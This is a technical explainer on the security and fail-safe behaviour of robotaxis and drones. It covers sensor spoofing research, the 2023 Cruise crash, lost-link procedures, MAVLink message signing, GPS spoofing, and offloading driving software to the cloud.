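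These are good results, but the 0.03 seconds can't be typical because the checks ran only every five seconds. A change made just after one check could go unnoticed until the next, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 69 metres in that time. The QCar's main computer also calculated the fingerprint, so an attacker with full control of that computer might fake it. Running the check on a separate security chip would be better.

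The QCar returned to normal operation as soon as the fingerprint was correct again, no matter how often this happened. An attacker who still had access could therefore change the files again. A robotaxi could restore its files once to stay in control, then finish the trip on the backup and wait for an inspection.

### Sensors that agree on something false

A fingerprint can't reveal a spoofed sensor, because the software is working as designed. Comparing sensors may not reveal it either. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker makes a camera and a lidar show the same nonexistent object. The study added a false car or pedestrian to each of 400 real street scenes from KITTI, a standard research dataset. Each false object was 20 to 40 metres ahead, at the same position in the image and the lidar data. The perception software accepted 176 of 200 cars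 and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

The test used edited recordings rather than an attack on a real vehicle. An attacker on the road would have to keep both illusions aligned to within about a tenth of a second as the car approached, possibly in bright sunlight. The test shows that the software has little defence once both sensors report the same false information, but it gives less evidence of how easily anyone could achieve that.

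The software's typical confidence in the false pedestrians was only 0.56, just above the cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 would have rejected more than half of the false pedestrians it accepted, but it would also make the car ignore some real ones. Looking for independent evidence is safer. Radar should detect a real car, and a solid object normally blocks the lidar's view of whatever is behind it.

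Work on real hardware suggests that lidar attacks are becoming more practical. Early demonstrations worked only on vehicles moving at up to 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that tracks a moving vehicle to test attacks at high speed and long distance (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). One of their attacks hides a real object, which is more dangerous than creating a false one because the vehicle detects nothing to brake for. This attack also works against newer lidars that mark their own laser pulses.

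An attacker may not need electronics to interfere with a vehicle's lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports real-world tests in which flat mirrors redirected lidar beams, creating false obstacles or hiding real ones. These errors disrupted Autoware, an open-source driving system.

Attackers can also mislead a vehicle about its position through its lidar, as they can with false satellite-navigation signals. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack and shows that inertial sensors can expose it. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, where outside light can't affect them. If the lidar data suggest that the car has slid two metres sideways but the inertial sensors measured no such movement, the car should treat the lidar as unreliable. Inertial estimates drift over time, though, so a slow enough deception might stay within the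 permitted error.

### What false alarms cost

Even rare false alarms can cause many needless stops across a large fleet. If a detector raises one false alarm in every 10,000 hours of driving, a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day would have one about every 20 months. Waymo's vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week, which is about 200,000 hours at an average of 20 mph, so the same detector would cause about 20 needless stops a week across the fleet. If each car had ten such detectors, each able to stop it, there would be about 200 needless stops a week.

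Real attacks are probably much rarer. If the fleet suffered one every four weeks, a single detector would raise 80 false alarms for each real one, even if it never missed an attack. Staff would soon come to expect false alarms, which an attacker could exploit.

The QCar's camera detector falls far short of this standard. If it judged ten samples a second, a 4% false-alarm rate would mean about 1,430 false alarms an hour. If false alarms were independent, requiring six suspicious samples in a row would cut this to one in roughly 7,000 hours and delay the response by only 0.6 seconds. But low sun can dazzle a camera for minutes, so checking with another type of sensor would probably help more than waiting longer.

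It also helps if the car first responds to an alarm by slowing down rather than stopping. A car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h while it compares its sensor readings loses a few seconds if the alarm is false, and needs about a third less braking distance if it is real. Designers can then use a sensitive detector to trigger the slowing and require stronger evidence before the car stops.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

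The rule "when in doubt, stop" helps in some situations but is too simple for others, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco shows. Koopman reconstructed the events from reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predictions put a pedestrian and a car in the next lane on a possible collision course, but its software didn't consider a collision between them |
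| −2.9 | The other car hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commanded braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, then ran over her |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connected while it was still moving |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

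The car detected the collision but misclassified it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. It classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent also found that the car had lost track of the woman and was wrong about its own position.

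The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, but it stopped because its wheels slipped against her body and the software treated the slip as a fault. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the left side throughout. No hardware had failed, so a second computer running the same software would probably have responded the same way.

At 1.78 seconds the car had already stopped. It lacked a rule to stay stopped, and a rule to stop when in doubt would have made little difference. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should locate every nearby pedestrian, including any underneath it, before it moves, and that a short wait for remote help is justified. The assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, so even a brief wait might have prevented the dragging.

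The car should also have responded to uncertainty by slowing earlier. It accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Braking immediately when she re-entered the lane would have avoided the impact.

Cruise had reason to prefer pulling over, because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and officials had complained. After a minor collision on a motorway, moving to the shoulder may well be safer than waiting in a live lane. But on a city street, a car that moves when it shouldn't may kill someone, which is far worse than the traffic jam it would cause by staying put unnecessarily.

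Cruise estimated that its software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. A fleet the size of Waymo's covers 10 million miles in two and a half weeks, so its designers can't dismiss events this rare.

Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision, with or without confirmation from a remote assistant. It didn't explain in the letter how the car first makes sure that nobody is trapped. An attacker could prevent confirmation by cutting the connection, so the car needs a rule that doesn't depend on confirmation. On a city street, that rule should probably be to stay still until someone at the scene releases the car.

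### Attackers who want the vehicle to stop

If a vehicle stops whenever it is unsure, anyone who can make it unsure can stop it. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan et al., 2022), cited in *MirrorGuard* (2026), searched systematically for weaknesses in planning software that let an attacker use physical objects to make a vehicle stop needlessly. Such an attack doesn't need to deceive the sensors, because the objects are real and the planner is too cautious about them.

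A forced stop may be a nuisance on a quiet street, but it could also help a robber trap a passenger, or cause a crash if the car brakes hard in fast traffic. Making the vehicle less cautious is a poor solution because it would put real pedestrians at greater risk.

One approach is to match the vehicle's response to how easily an outsider could cause the alarm. Anyone by the roadside can shine a light at a camera or jam a radio, so a blinded camera or jammed radio alone should lead the vehicle to slow down and look for a better place to stop. An alarm that the driving software has been changed can justify ending the trip, because changing the software requires much deeper access and few outsiders could fake the alarm. A likely collision has to trigger hard braking, even though a false obstacle can sometimes provoke it. Better evidence from different sensors is the defence against false obstacles.

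Where the car stops also matters. A car that suspects deception can drive slowly past the suspicious object if it has a clear lane, then stop somewhere busier and better lit. If it has to stop at once, it can keep the doors locked from the outside while letting the passenger out, and call for help over a second connection. The operator should also look for patterns, because five unexplained stops at the same junction in one evening are more likely to share a cause than to be separate faults.

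### What companies say happens when the connection drops

Jamming the link to the operator is one of the simplest ways to test how cautiously a vehicle behaves. Markey asked the seven companies how they plan to handle a failed or degraded connection, and their letters describe noticeably different designs.

| Company | What its letter says about a lost or unanswered connection |
|---|---|
| Waymo | The car can keep driving safely until it finds an appropriate place to pull over |
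| Zoox | The ADS can operate fully without its remote staff, including pulling over by itself |
| Aurora | If no specialist answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | The car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop |
| Nuro | After a total loss of connection, the vehicle automatically comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | No fallback described; the car checks connection quality before it accepts direct control |
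| May Mobility | No fallback described; the company treated its internal policies as confidential |

Five of the seven companies therefore claim that the vehicle can reach safety alone, which is the least a driverless vehicle should do. Tesla and May Mobility may have similar designs, but outsiders can't tell from their letters. Tesla's omission matters more because its assistants can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph. If the connection drops while an assistant is driving, the car should brake immediately because it no longer has a driver.

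None of the companies said how long the connection must be down before the vehicle reacts. Motional wrote that it brings the vehicle to a safe state after a loss of connectivity "out of an abundance of caution". If the vehicle reacted after two seconds, a cheap jammer or an ordinary tunnel could stop every passing car. A car that kept driving for two hours without a connection couldn't receive notice from its operator of a closed street or an urgent safety problem.

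A graduated timer would avoid both extremes. A car could ignore a ten-second loss of contact, avoid joining a motorway after a minute, and look for a parking space after five minutes. It should not depend on the link to drive, so waiting for the timer is not dangerous. Cars that lose contact at the same time should also avoid stopping on the same street, a problem that the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan showed.

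Some research designs include a remote operator in the fallback. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) describe an onboard monitor, called a dependability cage, that tracks a zone around the vehicle that must stay free of obstacles. When the vehicle leaves its permitted operating conditions or breaks a safety requirement, responsibility passes gradually to an operator in a control centre. They tested the method with parcel delivery vehicles in a laboratory and on a test track.

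A remote operator can resolve situations that would leave an automatic system stuck, and German law already requires a technical supervisor for driverless vehicles. But handing control to an operator requires a fast, reliable network. An attacker who triggers the monitor and jams the link at the same time would leave the vehicle waiting for an operator who can't reach it. The monitor therefore needs an onboard stop to fall back on, and testers should cut the link during a handover to check that the stop works.

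## Command links and lost-link behaviour in uncrewed aircraft

A robotaxi that loses contact with its operator can pull over and wait, but an uncrewed aircraft, or drone, has to keep flying until it can land. A fixed-wing drone needs forward speed to stay up, and a small multirotor can hover only until its battery runs down, often within half an hour. A drone's minimal risk condition is a landing, and the nearest suitable place may be several kilometres away.

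Drones lose their links more often than cars do, because people have stronger reasons to attack them. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam radio and satellite-navigation signals every day, so military operators have to plan for a lost link on any flight.

### Command, telemetry and video

A drone typically has three links, which may share a radio.

| Link | What it carries | If someone listens | If someone forges it |
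|---|---|---|---|
| Command (ground to aircraft) | Routes, heights, orders to return or land | They learn the flight plan | They can redirect the aircraft or bring it down |
| Telemetry (aircraft to ground) | Position, speed, battery level | They can track the aircraft | The operator reacts to a false position |
| Video (aircraft to ground) | Camera pictures | They see what the operator is watching | The operator acts on a false scene |

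On small drones, command and telemetry often share a radio that carries 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). Live video needs far more capacity and usually has its own channel. Designers can therefore protect one link and leave another unprotected, as the US military did with the Predator.

### The open Predator video feed

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had regularly captured live video from American Predator drones using software that cost as little as $25.95. American forces had found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop that July. Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) reproduces the opening of the story, by Gorman, Dreazen and Cole.

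The militants could watch the video, but a senior defence official said there was no evidence that they had jammed the aircraft's signals or taken control, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The video was still useful to them because it could show which buildings and roads the Americans were interested in.

According to The Daily Beast (2009), Washington had known since the 1990s that the feed was open, but did not expect any enemy in the region to work out how to tap it. *17th December 2009* (Willison, 2009) quotes a passage from the Journal in which officials said that a fix would have caused delays and raised the Predator's price. Some officials also worried that encryption would make it harder to share urgent data within the military and with allies.

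The worry about sharing was reasonable. Every receiver needs a key that somebody has to deliver and replace, and a soldier with the wrong key sees a blank screen. Changing keys with each mission would limit the damage from a captured receiver but add to this work. The assumption about adversaries was much weaker, because an aircraft can stay in service for decades while the equipment for intercepting it gets cheaper.

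### What MAVLink signing protects

Many civil and military drones use MAVLink, an open protocol for commands and telemetry. The two main open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, support it. MAVLink 1 had no authentication, so anyone who could transmit on the right frequency could send commands. MAVLink 2 added optional message signing.

The two ends share a 32-byte secret key. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the calculation, which in simplified form is:

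signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + packet + link number + timestamp)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a fixed-length fingerprint. The MAVLink "signature", which is computed with SHA-256, is a message authentication code. The receiver discards a packet if the code is wrong. To block replays, it also discards a packet whose timestamp is older than that of the previous packet on the same stream, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

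A forger would need about 3,700 years on average to guess the 48-bit signature over a radio running at 250 kilobits per second, which can carry about 1,200 of the shortest signed packets each second.

The weak points are in how people use signing. It is off by default in PX4, and PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that turning it on has no effect until the operator loads a key. The autopilot accepts a new key only over USB, which prevents remote attackers from changing it. But the key is stored on the aircraft's memory card, so anyone who finds a crashed drone can read it. Operators should therefore give each aircraft its own key.

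In March 2026, PX4's default of leaving message signing off was officially listed as a vulnerability in MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026). Without signing, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command shell on the autopilot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises buyers to consider drones built on secure-by-design principles, and a drone that ships with authentication off fits that advice poorly.

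Even with message signing on, PX4 accepts three types of message unsigned, including reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. A false warning could divert a drone, so the autopilot should limit how far an avoidance manoeuvre can take it off its route.

The other gap is that a drone's clock may be months behind after a restart. MAVLink advises saving the latest timestamp at least once a minute. PX4 instead saves it when someone loads a key and at a clean shutdown, but most users switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The clock stays behind until the drone receives satellite time or a newer signed message. If an attacker is jamming satellite navigation, an old recorded command might pass the check. A battery-backed clock would close this gap.

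Adoption has been limited, which *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) attributes to hardware and performance constraints. Bandwidth can explain only part of this. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message, so at 20 messages a second it uses about 11% of the slowest common radio link but less than 1% of the fastest. Having to load keys by cable probably also discourages some operators.

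### Why MAVLink still has no encryption

Signed messages still travel in plain text. Anyone in range can read the aircraft's position and commands, but can't change them without the key. A developer posting as lm (2013) first proposed securing MAVLink in *RFC*, with authentication first and encryption as a long-term goal.

MAVLink still does not encrypt its messages. In *Regarding MAVLink Encryption*, Ajeet (December 2025) asked the maintainers whether they planned to add encryption. They replied in the forum thread *MAVLInk encryption* that they leave it to the radio or to a tunnel such as a virtual private network. One maintainer wrote that the team lacked the expertise to build, validate or maintain encryption, and doubted that it would ever be added. He also pointed out that internet security methods tend to fail on slow radio links.

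Work on a military extension called MAVLink-M started in May 2026. Dronecode, the foundation hosting the work, described an early scope that covers targeting, arming payloads and controlling them remotely, but not encryption.

The maintainers' caution is sensible, since badly designed encryption can give operators false confidence. Leaving encryption to the radio is also risky. Common telemetry radios can encrypt with AES, a standard cipher, but every radio in the network uses the same fixed key, so one captured aircraft can expose the rest.

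Mobile networks encrypt the radio signal only as far as the base station. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment on a 5G network in which a compromised base station changed a command after decrypting it. The drone carried out the altered command while the session appeared normal at the ground station. Signing the command at its source would have exposed the change. An encrypted tunnel from the ground station to the aircraft would also have kept the command private.

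Protecting these links against quantum computers is harder still. The forum proposal *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* would sign each command with the ML-DSA-87 algorithm and protect telemetry with a short code. Creating a signature took half a millisecond on the proposer's test processor, but each signature is 4,627 bytes long and takes nearly two seconds to send over the slowest telemetry radio. That delay might be acceptable for a new route but would be too long for steering.

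### A lost-link procedure, step by step

Suppose a delivery drone that cruises at 15 metres a second loses its link 5 kilometres from base. A reasonable procedure, with illustrative numbers, might run as follows:

1. **Timeout.** The ground station sends a signed heartbeat every second. After five seconds without one, the drone treats the link as lost. It has flown 75 metres in that time. Unsigned heartbeats shouldn't count, or an intruder could keep the drone from noticing that its operator has gone.
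2. **Hold.** The drone hovers for 30 seconds, because many dropouts end by themselves. A fixed-wing aircraft would circle.
3. **Climb.** Hills and buildings block radio signals, so an extra 30 metres of height may restore the link, and it helps the drone clear obstacles on the way home. The drone has to stay below its height limit, and climbing can also bring it into view of more distant jammers.
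4. **Return or divert.** The flight home takes about five and a half minutes in still air but 12 minutes against a headwind of 8 metres a second. If the battery will last only ten, the drone goes to a closer landing place that the operator surveyed before the flight.
5. **Terminate the flight.** If the drone can't reach any landing place, or is about to leave its permitted area, it stops its motors and opens a parachute. Descending from 100 metres at 5 metres a second takes 20 seconds, during which the same wind carries it 160 metres.

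If the link returns while the drone is flying home, the drone should discard any queued commands and request a new one. An operator may also want to be able to terminate the flight remotely. The termination command needs its own key and strict limits, because anyone who can forge it can crash the aircraft onto whatever is below.

### Predictable returns and false positions

Air traffic controllers and other pilots need to know what a drone will do when it loses its command link. An advisory committee to the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended standard procedures for this situation. But a drone that always flies straight home is also predictable to an attacker, who can jam the link and wait along the route. In a war, the returning drone may lead the enemy to its operator.

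MAVLink messages can set a drone's home position and the boundaries of its permitted area, as *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) explains. Someone who can forge these messages could change where the drone goes when it loses contact. The autopilot should store the home position and alternatives before take-off and accept in-flight changes to them only with separate authorisation.

Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, can have a similar effect without interfering with the command link. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) points out that return-to-home functions and no-fly zones both rely on satellite navigation. If a false signal gives a drone the wrong position, the drone will set off for home in the wrong direction.

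In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 stealth drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that his colleagues had jammed its link so that it headed for home, then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the cause of the loss has never become public. In a 2012 test, Todd Humphreys and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin showed that false GPS signals could make a small hovering helicopter drone descend.

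Several cross-checks help detect or prevent faked navigation signals, but each has a limit. A receiver that uses two frequencies forces an attacker to fake both consistently, but in 2022 over 90% of mass-market receivers used only one. Europe's Galileo system now signs its civil navigation data, which prevents attackers from forging the data but not from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay.

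As in cars, inertial sensors help detect false satellite positions but can miss a slow deception. If the drone tolerates a difference of half a metre a second between the inertial and satellite readings, an attacker could pull it 300 metres off course in ten minutes. Comparing camera images with a stored map avoids this build-up of error, but works poorly over water or fresh snow, or in the dark.

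Once a drone detects that its satellite position is unreliable, it needs another way to navigate home. *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack* (Rigoni, Scremin and Conti, 2024) proposes a lightweight method for returning to the take-off point without satellite navigation, and reports strong performance even in wind. Wind is a severe test for this kind of navigation because a drone steering only by compass and airspeed drifts 300 metres every minute in an unmeasured 5-metre-a-second wind. If no backup can keep the position error small, landing soon is safer than attempting a long return.

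### Civil rules in December 2026

In the United States, most commercial drones can't fly beyond the operator's sight without an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108, in August 2025. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was due by 7 December.

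According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would require operators to have adequate communications coverage and a procedure for losing contact with the drone, and to report losses of control or communication. The fact sheet gives no standard timeout or sequence of manoeuvres for a lost link. This allows for differences between aircraft, but it means two drones over the same suburb could respond differently to the same jammer.

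The proposed cybersecurity rules would require operators to protect their networks, limit each employee's access to what the job requires, plan for attacks and review their policies every year. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) notes that operators would have to report a security incident within 96 hours of when it occurs, rather than when they discover it. An operator that discovered an intrusion a week after it began would already have missed the deadline.

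Manufacturers would have to protect drones against what the FAA's summary calls "intentional electronic interference". Crowell & Moring explain that the legal term behind that phrase covers malware and supply-chain attacks but excludes electromagnetic jamming. The lost-link procedure would therefore be the main protection against a jammer, and the operator would be responsible for it.

A drone that has lost its operator still has to avoid other aircraft. GAO found in 2026 that the FAA had not identified further steps towards two-way communication between drones and crewed aircraft. The proposal would require drones to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. These broadcasts are not authenticated, so a forged one could make a drone avoid an aircraft that does not exist.

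The EU's 2019 product rules are more specific for some classes of small drone. They require the command link to be protected against unauthorised access. If the link is lost, the drone must reliably recover it or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

### Fibre-optic control and onboard autonomy

A drone that turns back whenever it meets a jammer is of little use at the front, so armed forces need a control link that keeps working under jamming. Since 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian forces have flown small attack drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so radio equipment can't jam or intercept them. The pilot steers by camera, so false satellite navigation signals matter much less.

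A fibre-optic cable lets a person control the aircraft for the whole flight, but only within the cable's length, commonly 10 to 20 kilometres. The spool adds weight that could otherwise go to the battery or payload. The fibre can also snag or break, and it may lead a searcher back towards the launch point. It is impractical for city deliveries because every trip would leave a strand of fibre behind, but a short tether suits a drone that watches one site.

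Other military drones handle the loss of the link with onboard software. Some find their way by comparing camera images with stored maps. Others lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest, on their own. These methods let the drone continue without a link, but smoke, decoys or an old map can cause it to misidentify a place or object, and the pilot may no longer be able to intervene.

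A drone that ignores its radio after take-off can't obey a forged command, but its operator also can't call it back if a rescue helicopter arrives or someone spots a mistake in the destination. As a compromise, the drone can accept only signed orders that make the flight safer, such as "return" or "land now". An attacker can still jam those orders, so the designer has to decide what the drone should do when it receives no signal.

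When an uncrewed aircraft loses its command link, it can either continue its mission, which lets a jammer prevent a recall, or return home, which lets a jammer end any flight. Returning home is clearly the better choice for a delivery drone, since the worst result is usually a late parcel. An armed drone that continues through jamming may reach its target, but its operator can no longer stop an attack if civilians appear there.

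## Running part of the driving software in the cloud

Some researchers want cars in cities to send part of their sensor data to a data centre, where a bigger computer can analyse it and reply within a fraction of a second. Engineers call this offloading. The idea depends on the car staying connected, and cars in a city usually have better coverage than a drone that may lose its link at any moment and so has to carry all the software it needs to land. Unlike remote assistance, offloading involves no person, and the car would send requests several times a second instead of only when it is stuck.

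### The argument for offloading

The best-developed case comes from Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer*, they ran the same object-detection software on Nvidia's Orin, a chip made for vehicles, and on the A100, a data-centre chip with the same architecture. The largest model took 1.53 seconds per image on the Orin and 0.18 seconds on the A100. A second and a half is too long for a car to take to detect a cyclist ahead, so its designers have to choose a smaller and less accurate model.

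Heat, power consumption and price make it hard to put a data-centre chip in every car. *Managing Bandwidth* (2024), a later paper from Berkeley, puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at about $40,000, compared with $30,000 for a new Tesla. It also notes that cars and other light vehicles on American roads are 12.5 years old on average, and that owners bring in only 52–64% of recalled vehicles for free repairs, so many cars would probably never get a new chip. This argument is weaker for robotaxis, because their operators own the cars and can upgrade them at the depot.

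The Berkeley design doesn't require a reliable network, because the car always runs its onboard model and uses the cloud's answer only if it arrives before a deadline. On a drive through San Francisco, the team measured a median round trip of 68 milliseconds over 5G, but one message in ten took more than 336 milliseconds and one in a hundred took more than three seconds. In simulation, when replies were that slow, a car that relied on the cloud alone did worse than a car with only onboard software, but a car that used both with a deadline did not.

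The cloud can also plan for unlikely events. In another simulation, a pedestrian stepped out 10 metres ahead of the car. The car had already stored a swerve that the cloud had worked out for that case, which cut the response time from 500 to 400 milliseconds and avoided the collision. This use suits a fail-safe design because the car still has the plan if the connection drops.

### How TURBO shares out the connection

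The 2023 study left out the delay that limited bandwidth causes when a car uploads large images. Schafhalter, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *TURBO*, included it:

total delay = execution time + round-trip time + input size ÷ bandwidth

The last term can be the largest because an autonomous vehicle's sensors produce over 8 gigabits a second, about 80 times the 100 megabits per second (Mbps) that the team cites as 5G's upload target.

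TURBO, the team's system, first works out what each cloud model is worth at a given bandwidth. An answer that misses the deadline is worth nothing, because the car has already acted on its onboard result. The value is therefore a step:

value = the model's accuracy if total delay ≤ deadline, otherwise 0

Setting the total delay equal to the deadline gives the bandwidth at which the step occurs:

minimum bandwidth = input size ÷ (deadline − execution time − round-trip time)

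Suppose the input is 8 megabits, the deadline is 200 milliseconds, the cloud model takes 60 milliseconds and the round trip takes 40. That leaves 100 milliseconds for the upload, so the car needs 80 Mbps. With less, the result arrives too late to use, and more bandwidth brings no further benefit. If the round trip rises to 100 milliseconds, only 40 are left for the upload and the car needs 200 Mbps, twice the 5G target. If it rises to 140 milliseconds, no time is left for the upload, so no amount of bandwidth is enough.

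TURBO can therefore choose from several cloud models for each task, each with its own minimum bandwidth. It can also compress the images, which takes a little time and loses some accuracy but makes the upload much smaller. The team prepared 35 combinations of model and compression for object detection alone.

The last step is to divide the available bandwidth between tasks. The table gives an invented example for a car with 85 Mbps.

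| Task and cloud model | Onboard accuracy (%) | Cloud accuracy (%) | Bandwidth needed (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera, medium model | 30 | 38 | 40 |
| Front camera, large model | 30 | 42 | 80 |
| Left camera, medium model | 30 | 37 | 40 |
| Motion prediction | 22 | 40 | 1 |

If the three tasks share the connection equally, each gets 28 Mbps. Only motion prediction improves, for a total gain of 18 points, and the cameras' shares are wasted. If the car gives 40 Mbps to each camera and 1 Mbps to motion prediction, all three improve and the total gain is 33 points. Running the large front-camera model instead would use up the bandwidth that the left camera needs, and the total gain would be only 30 points.

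TURBO finds the best combination with an integer linear program, a standard method for choosing among yes-or-no options under a limit. It allows one model per task, and the chosen models' minimum bandwidths must add up to no more than the connection can carry. In the road test, the car repeated the calculation every half second, and each run took 14 milliseconds on average.

### Accuracy gains and what they leave open

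The team tested TURBO on recordings from Waymo's cars, with one detection task for each of five cameras and one motion prediction task. With a fixed round-trip time of 20 milliseconds, TURBO raised average accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over onboard models alone. With only 150 Mbps, the gain was up to 10 points.

Part of this gain requires little bandwidth. The cloud's motion-prediction model scored 40% and the onboard one 22%, so using the cloud for this task alone raises the average score across six tasks by 3 points. Each request takes less than 0.15 megabits because it contains only the positions of nearby road users. An operator with a poor connection could run motion prediction in the cloud and keep processing camera images onboard.

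The results were weaker in a two-hour road test, in which the researchers drove a Ford Explorer with three webcams and a 5G hotspot and used a cloud server 600 miles away. Upload bandwidth ranged from 0.8 Mbps at the 5th percentile to 56 Mbps at the 95th, and round trips took from about 60 milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. The team suspected that its antenna limited the speed, since other studies have measured much faster 5G from moving cars. During five minutes of good coverage, 88% of requests succeeded and average accuracy rose by 4.1 points. When the connection was poor, the system continued with its onboard results, though it never controlled the car during the test.

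None of these results shows that offloading prevents crashes, because a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. The accuracy score, mean average precision, measures how well a model's boxes match the real objects and penalises boxes around things that aren't there. In one of the team's examples, the onboard model missed a pedestrian beside the road and scored 25%. The best cloud model found the pedestrian but drew a faulty box around a distant car, and scored 75%. Missing the pedestrian is a far more serious error than drawing the faulty box, but the score doesn't reflect that.

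TURBO also gave every camera equal weight in its average, although a missed object in front usually matters more than one at the side. Its formula allows other weights, but nobody has established the right ones, and *Managing Bandwidth* calls each component's contribution to driving an open problem. The onboard model used as the baseline was an open-source detector that relied only on cameras, so a robotaxi that also has lidar, radar and its maker's own software might gain much less from the cloud.

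### Could New York's networks carry it?

TURBO adds cloud models to a car that already has a full set of onboard ones. In July, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) asked in *Can the Cloud Drive?* whether the cloud could replace some of the onboard hardware. They modelled New York City, with 2.2 million vehicles and about 10,000 mobile cell sites.

The largest model is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, reasons about the scene in words and produces a path. The car can upload raw sensor data at 100 Mbps, process the images partly on board and upload the resulting features at 25 Mbps, or do most of the processing on board and upload short queries at 3 Mbps.

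Parsa and colleagues set two time limits for answers from the cloud. An answer used to steer the car in the current planning cycle must arrive within 100 milliseconds. An answer used only to refine a longer-term plan may take 300 milliseconds, if an onboard controller can handle anything urgent. In both cases, no more than one answer in 100,000 may be late.

The table shows their findings for feature uploads. The middle column assumes that 45% of the autonomous vehicles are driving at once.

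| Network | Share of the city's vehicles it could serve | Can the largest model meet the 100-millisecond limit in a busy area? |
|---|---|---|
| 5G | About 9% | No |
| 5G-Advanced, an upgrade of 5G | Somewhere between 10% and 30% | No, at any time in the period studied |
| 6G, the planned successor | More | From about 2028 |

Raw uploads from about 2% of vehicles would overload 5G. 5G-Advanced could serve about 27 active cars per cell, and an average cell would have about 10 if a tenth of the city's vehicles were autonomous. But according to the study, the busiest cells may carry three to five times the average load, which would mean 30 to 50 cars, so 5G-Advanced may not be enough at rush hour. The study's 6G figures come from official targets, not from working networks.

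Computing is also too slow at first for the largest model, which could meet the 300-millisecond limit from 2026. On a 2025 data-centre chip, sensing, computing and acting take 132 to 164 milliseconds before any network delay. The chip spends most of that time rereading the model's weights from memory for each word or path point it generates, so more network bandwidth doesn't help.

This estimate may be too pessimistic. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that an Nvidia model of this kind drove a test vehicle through city streets and that the model ran in 99 milliseconds on a workstation chip. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the time for the same model from 704 to 155 milliseconds in a different setup, mostly without losing accuracy. Parsa and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient number formats and decoding methods could bring their dates forward by several years. But faster software makes it easier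 to run the model in the car, which weakens the reason for offloading it.

### Who would save money

Parsa and colleagues put the yearly cost of onboard hardware for the largest model at $8,500 per vehicle. Uploading features would avoid about $6,900 of this, and the rest would pay for the hardware the car still needs to process the images. Private cars are parked about 95% of the time, so many of them can share one cloud chip. Sharing saves much less for robotaxis, which are busy most of the day.

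The comparison leaves out the onboard controller that the 300-millisecond limit requires. This probably matters little if a compact driving model is good enough, because its hardware costs about $400 a year. If the car must drive as well without the cloud as with it, it needs the full $8,500 of hardware and there is no saving.

Data can cost more than computing. Schafhalter and colleagues estimate $2.49 an hour to rent an H100 GPU and $2.78 an hour for a constant 100 Mbps upload, but the upload figure uses data prices from the cheapest tenth of countries. At American consumer prices, the upload costs $33.76 an hour. For a robotaxi driving 16 hours a day, about ten weeks of uploads would then cost as much as buying an H100. A fleet operator could negotiate much lower prices or use the cloud only in difficult places, but on these figures the financial case for using it in robotaxis is weak.

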